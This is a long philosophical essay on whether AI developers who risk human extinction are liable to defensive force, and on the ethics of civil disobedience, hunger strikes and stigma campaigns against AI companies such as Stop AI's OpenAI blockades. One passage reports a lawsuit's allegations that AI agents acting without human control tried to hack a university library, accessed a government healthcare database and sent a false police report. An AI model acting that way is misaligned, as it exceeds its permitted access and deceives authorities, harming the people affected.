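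Burri begins by helping McMahan explain why the driver is responsible for the threat she poses but the caller in Cell Phone is not. She replaces the caller with a man who flips a light switch and, through a string of coincidences, sends a lethal flash of lightning into his neighbour's house. A numerical risk threshold won't separate him from the driver, because the size of a risk depends on how one classifies the act. Someone walking a gentle dog, for example, can be classed as a dog walker, an experienced dog walker or a person who walked a dog in 2018, and each group has a different accident rate. Burri suggests asking instead whether people may perform the act only if they take certain precautions. Drivers must train, stay sober and slow down in bad weather, but nobody has to take precautions before turning on a light.

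AI development is clearly a risky activity by that test. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American law already requires AI companies to take reasonable care, and that several companies had started testing their systems for dangerous capabilities. It is less clear what the courts will count as reasonable care.

Burri's main objection is to the idea that fairness requires the risk-taker to suffer the harm. This idea draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but not necessarily through their own choices. She argues that luck egalitarianism supports making risk-takers bear the harm only if five conditions hold:

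1. Everyone has equally good opportunities in life.
2. The risk-taker could reasonably have avoided the gamble.
3. Everyone knows that risk-takers are expected to absorb the harm they threaten.
4. Some independent moral reason supports this rule.
5. People do not all impose similar risks on one another.

Burri's examples show why these conditions matter. Suppose the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, and the pedestrian loves walking. She gambled only to get what he already had, and it is not obviously fair that she should die. Or suppose the pedestrian drives as often as she does. Then they made the same choices, and she is the one whose car failed. Burri concludes that the conditions don't generally hold in the actual world, so taking a permissible risk does not generally make someone liable.

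Developers meet some of the conditions better than drivers do. A skilled engineer can usually find other well-paid work, and ordinary people don't expose developers to any comparable danger in return. But people's opportunities are very unequal, and there is no widely known rule that developers must bear whatever harm they threaten. So if their work is permissible, Burri's argument implies that responsibility alone doesn't make them liable.

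It doesn't protect anyone whose work is impermissible. Burri thinks liability more plausibly depends on culpability, because a person who could have known he ought not to act has no reasonable complaint about bearing the harm, however unjust his society is. This view leaves the indifferent developer liable and helps the accepting developer only if his evidence supports the gamble. In a later article, *Defensive Liability* (2022), Burri argues that defensive liability is about enforcing rights against interference, not sharing burdens fairly. She says McMahan's account could survive this change, but the change makes accounts based on what is impermissible from the agent's own point of view look especially promising.

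### Bearing the cost

Frowe argues the opposite, that even a permissible risk can make someone liable. Quong treats the right that others not take a risk and the right not to suffer the harm if it comes as going together, but Frowe separates them. Suppose Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his and his car hits Alice's fence. He was allowed to drive, but he still owes her for the fence. If she can stop the car by damaging it before it reaches the fence, she may do so, and she owes him nothing. On Frowe's account, people may take risks for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable consequences, which includes not fighting off the people they endanger.

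Quong objects that this would prohibit too much. He says many victims can't defend themselves, and if only 40% of victims could recover compensation, risky activities would have to stop in the remaining cases. Frowe replies that a risky activity can be permissible as long as a high enough proportion of potential victims can either defend themselves or recover compensation.

If AI caused extinction, nobody would survive to receive compensation, and people might not notice the danger in time to defend themselves. A developer could say that he does bear the cost, because he would die too. But his death would not reduce anyone else's loss, as compensation would. On Frowe's account, then, the shared benefits of AI don't permit a company to impose this risk for its own benefit. She allows that people appointed by the community to act on its behalf, such as paramedics, may not have to bear the costs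 of the risks they take. No public has appointed an AI company to risk everyone's lives, although a government could try to give one that role.

Frowe's account, like McMahan's, doesn't support using force early. She says a risk-taker becomes liable only when the harm will otherwise happen and proportionate force would avert it. A developer could therefore be acting wrongly today without yet being liable to any force.

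### Paying in advance

If nobody can pay after an extinction, perhaps developers could pay beforehand. Ordinary lawsuits provide little help. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to avoid harms bigger than its total worth. Courts can also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, making a company pay even if it took every precaution. This is close to Frowe's principle. But courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and a company held strictly liable still can't pay more than it has.

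In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Filan, law professor Gabriel Weil offers a possible solution. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the plaintiff's actual loss, after near misses. If an AI system injured a few people in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would ask what risks the company should have known it was taking when it released the system, and make it pay for those as well.

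In Weil's example, the probability that a system kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is 1 in a million. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the company should expect to pay about $81 billion. Insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, according to Weil. The award after any one near miss would have to be even larger, because some dangerous systems never cause a near miss. If only one in ten did, each award would have to be ten times as high for companies to face the full cost.

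Weil's proposal for punitive damages could make companies much more careful, and it lets them work out how to make their systems safe, which they probably understand better than regulators do. American law would have to change, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. The proposal also depends on a near miss, since nobody can collect damages if the first serious failure kills everyone. And because the money goes to the few people who were injured, not to the billions who were endangered, the proposal is better at deterring companies than at making them compensate the people they put at risk.

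Investors could supply more money than insurers can. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The price of these bonds could push companies towards higher safety standards. The bonds could cover a disaster that kills thousands of people, but an extinction would leave nobody to receive the payout.

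Apocalypse insurance is meant to avoid this problem by having a company pay in advance everyone it endangers, in exchange for taking the risk. The price is a serious difficulty. In the online debate *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, one participant used a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valued the world at twenty times its annual output. Paying for that risk in equal yearly instalments would cost about $100 billion a year. By the same method, a 10% risk would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. Both figures are based only on economic output and leave out the value of people's lives.

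Participants also objected that there may be no sum a reasonable person would accept for a high chance of dying soon. One of them would take a 16% chance of death for a million dollars now, but would refuse any amount if he were already rich. If everyone has to agree, a single refusal blocks the deal. A company might also offer a share of the wealth its AI will create, which costs it nothing today and does not reduce the danger. The proposer agreed that the proposal was underspecified, and said it was meant to show that risking other people's lives without being able to cover the loss is a kind of theft.

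If people freely accepted a payment for bearing the risk, they could no longer complain that they had not consented. They could still complain if a government imposed the payment on them, though it might be fair, as compensation for a demolished house can be. No company has offered either kind of payment.

### If someone worse would build it

A developer who accepts everything so far might still say that he is making people safer. Suppose a careless rival will build the same kind of system, with a 20% chance of killing everyone. A more careful company can build it first, with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and then use its lead to prevent the rival's system from doing harm. If the careful company stops, the chance that everyone dies rises from 10% to 20%.

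This justification is in one way better than Engineer's in Trolley. She kills Workman to save other people, whereas the careful company reduces the danger to the same people it endangers. Each of them could have reason to be glad that it exists. Many philosophers hold that people who are justified in posing a threat are not liable. If stopping the company would increase the risk, harming its developers would avert nothing, so it could not count as defence. The claim that the company reduces the risk is stronger than the claim that someone else would do the same work anyway, which might show only that the developer makes no difference.

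This argument works only if the rival is likely to succeed, the careful company stays careful under pressure, and its own work does not make the rival more dangerous. The last condition is especially doubtful. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken other companies' reasons to be careful. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper summarising his 2005 book, Hugo de Garis predicted something similar among governments, because he thought neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead.

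In a slightly different version of the example, the careful company and its rival are equally likely to finish first, and competition makes the rival hurry, which raises the risk from its system to 30%. The overall risk is then 20%, the average of the careful company's 10% and the rival's 30%. This is the same as if the careful company had never started. If competition also makes the careful company take fewer precautions, its participation has made everyone less safe.

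Every company in a race can believe that it is the most careful, but they can't all be right. A developer who believes this also has reason to look for ways to stop the race, such as an enforceable agreement that binds his rivals too. The chief executives' call in September 2026 for slower development is some evidence that they take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that their companies reduce it.

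A developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that he is reducing the risk. Suppose that Engineer diverts a trolley towards Workman to save five people on the main track, who turn out to be mannequins. She had good evidence that they were people, and she knew that Workman had a right not to be killed, but she thought that saving five lives outweighed it. On the culpability account she isn't liable, because her mistake was reasonable. McMahan's account suggests that she is, because she chose to do something that she knew was dangerous and that was in fact unjustified.

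She apparently isn't liable on Quong's account either. Clark (2026) objects to this kind of verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark also argues that Quong's idea of treating people "as if" they lack rights, properly understood, supports Thomson's causal account, on which sincerity is irrelevant. Christie argues in *Mortal Mistakes* that Quong has no good basis for rejecting the relevance of culpability.

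A sincere belief fully protects a developer from liability only on some accounts. Where culpability matters, the belief must also be reasonable. The engineer saw what looked like five people and had seconds to decide, whereas a developer has years to check whether his rivals are as close as he thinks, and he may have a large financial stake in the answer. If he has never asked what would change his mind, his sincerity doesn't excuse much.

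### Worthy successors

Successionists can grant that AI might end humanity but deny that this would be a disaster. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is the most careful philosophical case for this view. He assumes that people will be able to create conscious artificial minds that can love, feel joy and write novels, without human faults such as cruelty or misfortunes such as ageing. He thinks that once such beings could live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, people should arrange their own extinction to make room for them.

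Shiller starts from a principle that most people would accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves a little by making future generations much worse off. This holds even if our choice determines who those future people will be, as in the case of Alma, who depletes the world's resources. In such cases, he argues, we make no particular person's life worse, so the principle must tell us to prefer a future with better lives over one with worse lives. If so, we should also accept small sacrifices to make the future much better, and artificial successors would make it better still.

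One can dispute the last step. Many people think we must not ruin the lives of those who come after us, but have no comparable duty to replace them with happier beings. Shiller expects readers to feel attached to their own species, but finds no strong justification for preferring that it continue.

Even if he is right, his argument doesn't support an AI company that risks killing people. He says it doesn't justify forcing extinction on living people who don't want it, and he doesn't want anyone to commit suicide. He imagines humanity dwindling over generations as people choose to have artificial descendants, and he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. His principle requires only sacrifices that are small compared with the benefit, in a transition that the last humans could live through in relative comfort. A developer who can't control his system also can't promise that its successors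 would be happy, or even conscious.

A more ruthless successionist could drop these restrictions and argue that trillions of wonderful artificial lives would outweigh the deaths of eight billion people, so that building a dangerous system is the lesser evil. The Cosmists in de Garis's book have a similar outlook. They want to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans, and regard humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of life. Arguing for such a view threatens nobody, so it can't make anyone liable to force. The relevant question is whether the view could justify someone who acts on it.

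### Whether the victims may resist

Even if it could, the people the ruthless successionist endangers would keep their rights, as Workman does in Trolley. Philosophers disagree about what such victims may do to save themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Trolley in which Engineer is about to send the trolley towards Workman to save five other people. Workman has a grenade and can use it to destroy the switch, which would kill Engineer and leave the five to die. Many people think Workman is permitted to do this. If so, two people can each be justified in trying to kill the other, which some philosophers regard as a paradox.

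Several philosophers, including Uwe Steinhoff, think Engineer is liable because she threatens someone who has done nothing to lose his rights, and her good reason for doing so makes no difference. Steinhoff thinks Workman may kill her even though the five will then die. McMahan, Quong and Frowe deny that she is liable but disagree about what Workman may do. Quong thinks he may kill her, at least if the five would still be saved, because he may give his own life priority. McMahan thinks he may not kill her but may jam the switch by remote control, which would harm nobody directly, even though the five would die as a result. Frowe thinks he may not do even that, because Engineer is usually required to save the five, and morality can't both require her to do it and permit Workman to stop her.

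For the people exposed to AI risk, the equivalent of jamming the switch might be a law that prevents the system from being built. Steinhoff and McMahan would accept such a law. Frowe's view seems to imply that if the successionist were truly justified and required to act, people would have to let themselves be replaced without passing a law against it, which is very hard to believe. But Frowe's reasoning depends on a duty to rescue people who will otherwise die. Unlike the people on the track, artificial beings who don't yet exist are not in danger, and they won't die if nobody creates them. One can therefore accept her view of Workman and still think that humanity may refuse to be replaced.

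The careful company differs from the successionist because, if it really does halve everyone's risk of death, people who resist it endanger everyone else now alive. This makes Frowe's objection to resistance much stronger. Steinhoff's view also helps the resisters less, because a person who stops the company increases the danger to himself too.

### When both sides claim self-defence

De Garis described a war that he feared but did not recommend, in which each side acts on its own view of who is the aggressor. He predicted that the Cosmists would face the Terrans, who oppose building artilects because the machines might wipe out humanity. The Terrans complain that the Cosmists are selfish to gamble with other people's lives. Because the Terrans would be helpless once artilects existed, they plan to strike first, and would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose billions of people. The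 Cosmists see this coming and arm themselves. In another essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis writes that the Cosmists "will defend themselves" and says that he is both a Cosmist and a Terran.

Both sides could sincerely claim self-defence, but the Terrans' claim is much weaker than they think. They plan to kill millions of people, most of whom would have built nothing and merely agreed with those who did. Such people are not liable on any of the accounts of liability, and they would be entitled to fight back. The few who were building a lethal system might be liable, and if so, they would have no right to resist an otherwise permissible defence. But each side would decide for itself who was liable, and a Cosmist who thought that artilects would be harmless would see the Terrans as murderers.

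De Garis's forecast of billions of deaths is not strong evidence, because he reached the figure by extending a graph from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Others expected less conflict. According to *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, an old mailing-list post, the roboticist Hans Moravec thought that AIs might develop in space and leave the Earth alone for a time. But if de Garis were right, the Terrans' strike would defeat its own purpose, because killing millions of people to save billions would start a war that killed billions.

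## The case for open, nonviolent law-breaking

People who block the door of an AI company's office for an afternoon have to explain why they may break laws that they expect other people to obey, though they needn't show that the company's developers are liable to harm. Philosophers have defended civil disobedience as a remedy for injustice, as a way to be heard in a democracy, and even as a duty. All three defences are harder to apply when the complaint is about a risk of extinction.

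### Rawls's conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that citizens of a nearly just democracy may break the law in protest only if the injustice is serious and clear and they have tried legal means in good faith and failed. They must also show fidelity to law by acting openly and nonviolently and accepting the legal consequences.

Rawls uses "serious injustice" mainly for violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, and for blatant denials of equal opportunity. He doesn't discuss exposing people to risk, but he counts the integrity of the person among the basic liberties, and a state that lets a private company take a one in ten chance of killing everyone does little to protect it. If the developers' own estimates are about right, the injustice is at least as serious as those Rawls had in mind.

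AI risk less obviously meets Rawls's requirement that the injustice be clear. He wanted to exclude most disputes over economic policy, because people who agree about justice can still disagree about what a tax or subsidy will do. AI risk resembles those disputes, since someone who shares the protesters' view of justice but thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million may see nothing to protest about. But anyone can see without a forecast that some companies are imposing a risk that their own leaders call serious, and that nobody has asked the people exposed to it. This narrower complaint supports independent scrutiny or a public vote better than it supports a permanent ban.

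Rawls thought normal appeals must have failed before protesters break the law, but he didn't require them to have tried every legal method. He allowed that in extreme cases there may be no duty to begin with legal means at all. Opponents of AI development are still trying new legal methods. Nagle (2026) reported in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that four nonprofits asked a California court in November 2026 to freeze the development of the most advanced AI at five companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely on the state's unfair competition law. They allege, among other things, that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

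A protester who wants the same freeze has some reason now to wait for the court to rule. How long she should wait depends on how soon the danger might come, and anyone who expects a catastrophe within two or three years can't be confident that a lawsuit will end before then.

Rawls's account is also an awkward fit for AI because he pictured a minority appealing to the majority's sense of justice, whereas extinction would kill the majority too. If most voters believed in the danger, they could elect people who would act on it. Protesters therefore have to explain why voters haven't done so. Perhaps voters have heard the warnings and don't believe them, or perhaps they have never had a chance to vote on the question.

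### Making a democracy listen

The legal scholar Daniel Markovits defends disobedience as a remedy for that second kind of failure. In *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), he argues that a political system sometimes doesn't properly consider an issue, perhaps because the parties avoid it or because an old decision is hard to reopen. Disobedience can force people to reconsider. On this view, protesters needn't show that the existing policy is unjust. But they are entitled only to a fresh hearing, and if the public reconsiders and still disagrees, this justification no longer applies.

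There is some evidence of such a failure. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers about the dangers of AI, was interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. He said that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these issues and are often very concerned. This gives the protesters only limited support, because someone can simply inform lawmakers who are willing to listen, and Leahy had already testified to Congress. The case for disobedience would be stronger if lawmakers knew about the danger and refused to discuss it.

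An American debate would still leave out most of the people at risk. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, but about 96% of humanity lives elsewhere and has no vote there. Many democratic theorists think that everyone seriously affected by a decision should have some say in it. By that standard, even a well-informed American majority couldn't authorise a risk to people in Nigeria or Brazil.

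The usual reply to protesters, that they lost the vote and should accept it, is weaker when the risk also falls on people abroad who had no vote. But a few activists in San Francisco don't represent everyone abroad, and many people in other countries may want the cures and cheap goods that developers promise. They also have governments that can negotiate for them, although most of those governments have little influence over an American company.

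Children alive today have a straightforward complaint, because they have no vote and would lose the most years of life. Future people are a harder case, since a person who is never born because humanity has died out can't have been denied a hearing. Concern for future generations is a good reason to protest, but that reason rests on how much extinction would destroy, not on democracy. The people who certainly would exist after a permanent ban have no vote either, and some of them might wish it had never passed.

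### A duty to resist

Rawls and Markovits argue that people *may* disobey the law, but in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Delmas argues that they sometimes *must* resist. She bases this on the reasons philosophers usually give for obeying the law, including duties to support just institutions, to be fair to others who do their share, and to rescue people from danger, as well as the obligations that members of a political community owe one another. Delmas argues that these duties also require people to resist when the law permits serious injustice.

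The duty to rescue is the most relevant to extinction. Someone who can save a drowning child with little sacrifice must do so, even if it means trespassing to reach the pond. But the rescuer knows that pulling the child out will save her, whereas one more person at a sit-in makes almost no difference to the chance of extinction. At most, then, people have a duty to join some effort that might work if enough others joined, and they can usually do that legally.

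Fairness applies more directly to people who use AI. A customer who enjoys a company's products benefits from work that endangers others who get much less from it. That gives him a reason to stop paying the company or to help change how it behaves, but not to chain its doors shut.

A duty to resist would also apply to people who oppose a ban on AI. A doctor who believes AI will soon cure the cancers killing her patients might think she too has a duty of rescue, which requires her to resist the ban. Delmas's argument gives people a strong reason to act against serious injustice, but it can't be used to determine who has identified that injustice correctly.

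### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its interim leader told KALW (2025) that the group was nonviolent and wanted a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Between October 2024 and February 2025, its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025, when members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the police told them that they were on private property and could continue their protest on the public sidewalk a few feet away. When they refused to move, the police cited them and cut the chain.

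KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* notes that the protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. One member announced through a bullhorn that the group would try to prevent OpenAI from building human-level AI. Another, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. They were describing an act of defence, but at a closed office they could only communicate with the public.

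Civil disobedience aims to change a law or policy, but it can target a private company, as it did in the American civil rights movement. In 1960 four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in a Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. They were protesting against both the shop's rule and the legal system that allowed it.

Woolworth's could end segregation at its own counters, but OpenAI can't end the risk from AI while its rivals keep building, and no company can grant a global ban. Blocking a company's door makes more sense as a way to get legislators' attention, and Stop AI has begun to approach legislators directly. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher who took part in the February blockade, later said that the group was turning to San Francisco's City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".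 A city government can't impose a global ban either, but it can pass resolutions and lobby those who might.

The protesters' fidelity to law was mixed. They acted in public, gave their names and admitted what they had done, and Kaufmyn said she was willing to accept the consequences. Pleading not guilty is compatible with accepting the consequences, because a defendant can argue that her act was justified and still submit to the verdict.

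In December 2025 the police arrested Reichstadter for apparently violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI. He had announced his plans online the day before, and openly defying a court order has a respectable precedent in Martin Luther King, who went to jail for it in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963. Another defendant, who had recently left Stop AI, missed a hearing in November 2025, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. On the same day OpenAI locked down its offices because of threats that the authorities believed came from him. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees. By warning the public, Stop AI acted as a nonviolent organisation should, but a movement that tells people everyone may soon die can't assume that all of them will stay nonviolent.

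### The trial and the necessity defence

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. The district attorney charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. Because she didn't deny blocking the door, her best hope was the necessity defence, which her lawyer planned to use, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The defence team had also served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, hoping to make him testify about the danger, but the court threw out the subpoena in December 2025.

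In its coverage of another protest trial in the same court, Local News Matters listed what a defendant in California has to show. The table applies those requirements to the February blockade.

| What the defendant must show | How it applies to the blockade |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Doubtful: extinction is harmful enough, but she expected it within years, not hours |
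| She had no alternative | Weak: she could have protested on the sidewalk, lobbied or supported a lawsuit |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent | Strong, if the risk of extinction is real |
| She believed at the time that the act was necessary | Fairly strong: she said that she and the others had decided to do everything they could |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Weak: a reasonable person might fear AI but doubt that chaining a closed office would make anyone safer |

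American courts have rarely been sympathetic to protesters who plead necessity. *United States v. Schoon* (1991) involved people who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest American policy in El Salvador. The federal appeals court held that necessity can never excuse breaking one law to protest a different law or policy, partly because protesters can always petition Congress. That ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but a recent decision by one of them was nearly as discouraging.

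The California case concerned Wayne Hsiung, co-founder of an animal rights group. He and hundreds of others converged on two poultry farms in 2018 and 2019 to document cruelty and remove animals, according to the Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken*. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected his necessity defence. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the judges thought months of preparation, including legal advice and training sessions, undermined his claim to have acted in an emergency. State law also gave him an official way to report cruelty, and there was no evidence that he had used it.

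People who bring a chain and lock have also planned ahead. Kaufmyn had a stronger claim than Hsiung to have lacked alternatives, because it is hard to say which official takes reports of a threat to the human species. But the judges required an emergency as well as a lack of alternatives. Requiring an emergency seems too strict for a danger that might give no clear warning.

The court did allow protesters a different defence. It reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions because the trial judge hadn't let him argue that he honestly but mistakenly believed necessity made his trespass legal. Such a mistake can be a defence to crimes that require a specific intent, including one that Kaufmyn was charged with, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. It isn't a defence to the simpler offence of refusing to leave.

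Kaufmyn's jury did hear about the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who has long warned about them, testified as an expert witness. His expertise wasn't needed to establish whether she had blocked a door, so the judge evidently allowed some evidence about why she did it. In Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, the judge wouldn't let Russell testify about extinction. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* quotes the judge as saying that he could testify to "the risks I've found credible".

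In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that the jurors weren't persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. The prosecutor praised them for focusing on the facts and the law. Stop AI had said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction, and Kaufmyn said the verdict left her "disappointed in humans". But the verdict is weak evidence of what the jurors thought about the risk of extinction. A juror could have believed everything Russell said and still concluded that blocking a closed office for a while wouldn't reduce the risk.

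The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail and required her to serve seven. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying fines and fees, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the business interference charge because of free speech problems under the First Amendment.

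Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026. Democracy Now! reported that she was believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development, although Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail while awaiting trial. When the trial began, only Gazetteer SF had answered the group's emailed invitation to a press conference. Kaufmyn's sentence brought the group interviews and some coverage abroad. Rawls thought that accepting punishment helps convince the public that protesters are sincere, and in this case it also drew more attention to them.

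### Hunger strikes

In the autumn of 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He had fasted for two weeks over climate change in 2022, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). This time he wanted Anthropic's chief executive to meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for an end to AI development. The chief executive didn't respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

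Two other activists went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London in September 2025. They wanted the company to promise publicly that it would stop developing more advanced systems if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. Google DeepMind didn't make that promise during the strike.

In late November 2026, another hunger strike began outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was still fasting on 2 December, the tenth day. Protesters there used a sign to tell the company to stop "doing really stupid idea", apparently a play on the initials of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

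A fast on a public pavement usually breaks no law, so a hunger strike isn't strictly civil disobedience. Most of the harm falls on the striker himself, although his family may also suffer badly. A blockade instead burdens the company, employees who can't get to their desks, and sometimes passers-by.

A hunger strike can coerce people without persuading them, just as a blockade can. In 1932 Gandhi began a fast to the death, in prison, against a British plan to give India's "untouchable" castes their own electorates. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, agreed within days to give up the plan because he feared what would happen to his people if Gandhi died, but he still believed that they needed separate electorates.

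The strikers outside AI companies had far less power than Gandhi, and some of their demands were modest. A chief executive might grant an hour's meeting out of ordinary decency. But if he gave up AI development only to save a striker's life, he would be acting under coercion, and he would have no good answer to the mother of a sick child who then started a fast to make him resume. The London demand was better suited to a hunger strike, because the company could have agreed to it and lost nothing unless its rivals agreed too.

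A hunger strike can properly show that the striker means what he says. This matters because outsiders often doubt that people who predict extinction really expect it. Pho describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. A person who is willing to starve is at least acting as if the danger were real. But the strike is evidence about his beliefs, not about AI, and a mistaken forecast doesn't become more accurate when more people join the strike.

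Protesters can also use blockades either to persuade or to coerce. Ronald Dworkin drew the distinction in an essay on protests against American nuclear missiles in Europe, republished in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). Some protesters try to make the majority listen to their arguments, while others try to make a policy so burdensome that the majority abandons it. Dworkin thought the second strategy very hard to justify if the protesters' complaint is only that the policy is unwise, because a democratic majority is entitled to make unwise decisions. He was more willing to accept it against a policy that violates people's rights.

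There was almost no work for the February blockade to interrupt, so it could succeed only by persuading people. If a crowd kept OpenAI's offices shut for months, the company might give in without anyone changing their mind. Whether that could be justified depends partly on whether people have a right not to be exposed to the risk or developing AI is simply a bad gamble on everyone's behalf.

### Stigma and refusal to cooperate

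Opponents of AI development can pressure developers without breaking any law. Some want people to treat work at the leading companies as shameful, as many now treat work for tobacco companies. They argue that years of polite discussion have not slowed the companies, and that the public won't believe in a threat to everyone's children if those who warn about it remain friends with those who create it.

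Others who are just as worried about extinction accept part of this. They would call the work evil, but not everyone who does it, because a person can do something terrible without having a terrible character. They add that people who have already been called evil have little reason to listen or to change. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment responded in roughly that way in an online discussion. He took the risk seriously but said that comparisons with Nazi crimes made him not want to engage with the people who made them.

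Stigma can do harm even though it is lawful. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that social disapproval can control people's lives more thoroughly than the law does. No judge limits how long it lasts, and those who impose it can't easily undo it if they were wrong. A campaign can avoid most of this harm by criticising what a company is doing and inviting its staff to speak out or leave, rather than trying to make individual engineers miserable. Targeting individuals is also more likely to hurt junior staff than executives, who have money and lawyers to protect them.

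Refusing to work for a developer is easier to justify, because nobody owes a company their labour. It can also be effective. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

The people most likely to refuse these jobs are the ones most worried about the risk. If they all stay away, the companies will hire people who worry less, and an engineer who might have stopped a dangerous experiment won't be there to do so. This is a better argument for taking a job that could prevent such an experiment than for taking one that mainly makes the systems more powerful. If many skilled people refused at once, they could still slow the work or make it more expensive.

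### Contested facts, small minorities and bystanders

If a disputed forecast can justify breaking the law, anyone with an apocalyptic theory might claim the same justification. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had studied the possibility and found no danger, and the court dismissed the case. If sincere fear were enough to justify breaking the law, the two men would have been justified in chaining the laboratory's doors shut.

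A defender of Stop AI can reply that the people who ran the collider thought it was safe, whereas some leading AI developers say their own work might kill everyone. Those admissions make it fair to demand a public hearing, even if they don't show how large the risk is.

Some protesters rely on harms that are easier to check than a forecast of extinction. In August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of a Washington building where OpenAI has an office, and the police arrested 13 of them. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, quotes an organiser on jobs, drinking water and the political power of technology companies. From jail, Kaufmyn talked about surveillance, unemployment and suicides as well as extinction. These complaints can bring more people to a protest, but most of them are reasons for regulation, not a permanent ban. Protesters who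 want a ban still have to defend the extinction forecast.

Another objection is that a few technically minded people are trying to decide the future for everyone else. Stop AI's demonstrations at City Hall drew about 20 people, but a permanent global ban would affect billions, including patients who might have lived longer with better medicine. The developers are also a small technical minority, with far more power, but that doesn't give the protesters any authority.

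The protesters' better reply is that they aren't deciding anything. A sit-in that ends when the police arrive leaves the decision with the people who already held it, and the size of the group doesn't matter much if it only wants others to consider its argument. This reply works only while the disruption remains small. A group of 20 that shut down an industry could no longer say it was only asking to be heard.

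Protests also inconvenience people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Local News Matters covered the trial of seven people who stopped southbound traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge in April 2024 to protest American military support for Israel. Hundreds of people were stuck for about four hours. Prosecutors said those stuck had no food, water or bathrooms, some missed work or appointments, and the blockade put people at risk in a medical emergency. One defendant testified that she had assumed the authorities would open another lane, but the officer in charge said he never considered it.

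A jury convicted those protesters as well. Stein, a defence lawyer in San Francisco, argues that severe penalties for nonviolent protest frighten other people out of dissenting. She is right that long sentences can do this, and a society that prefers open protest to secret sabotage has a reason to keep the penalties for open protest low. But the drivers on the bridge still had a fair complaint, because they had not agreed to be part of the protest and most could do nothing about American foreign policy that afternoon.

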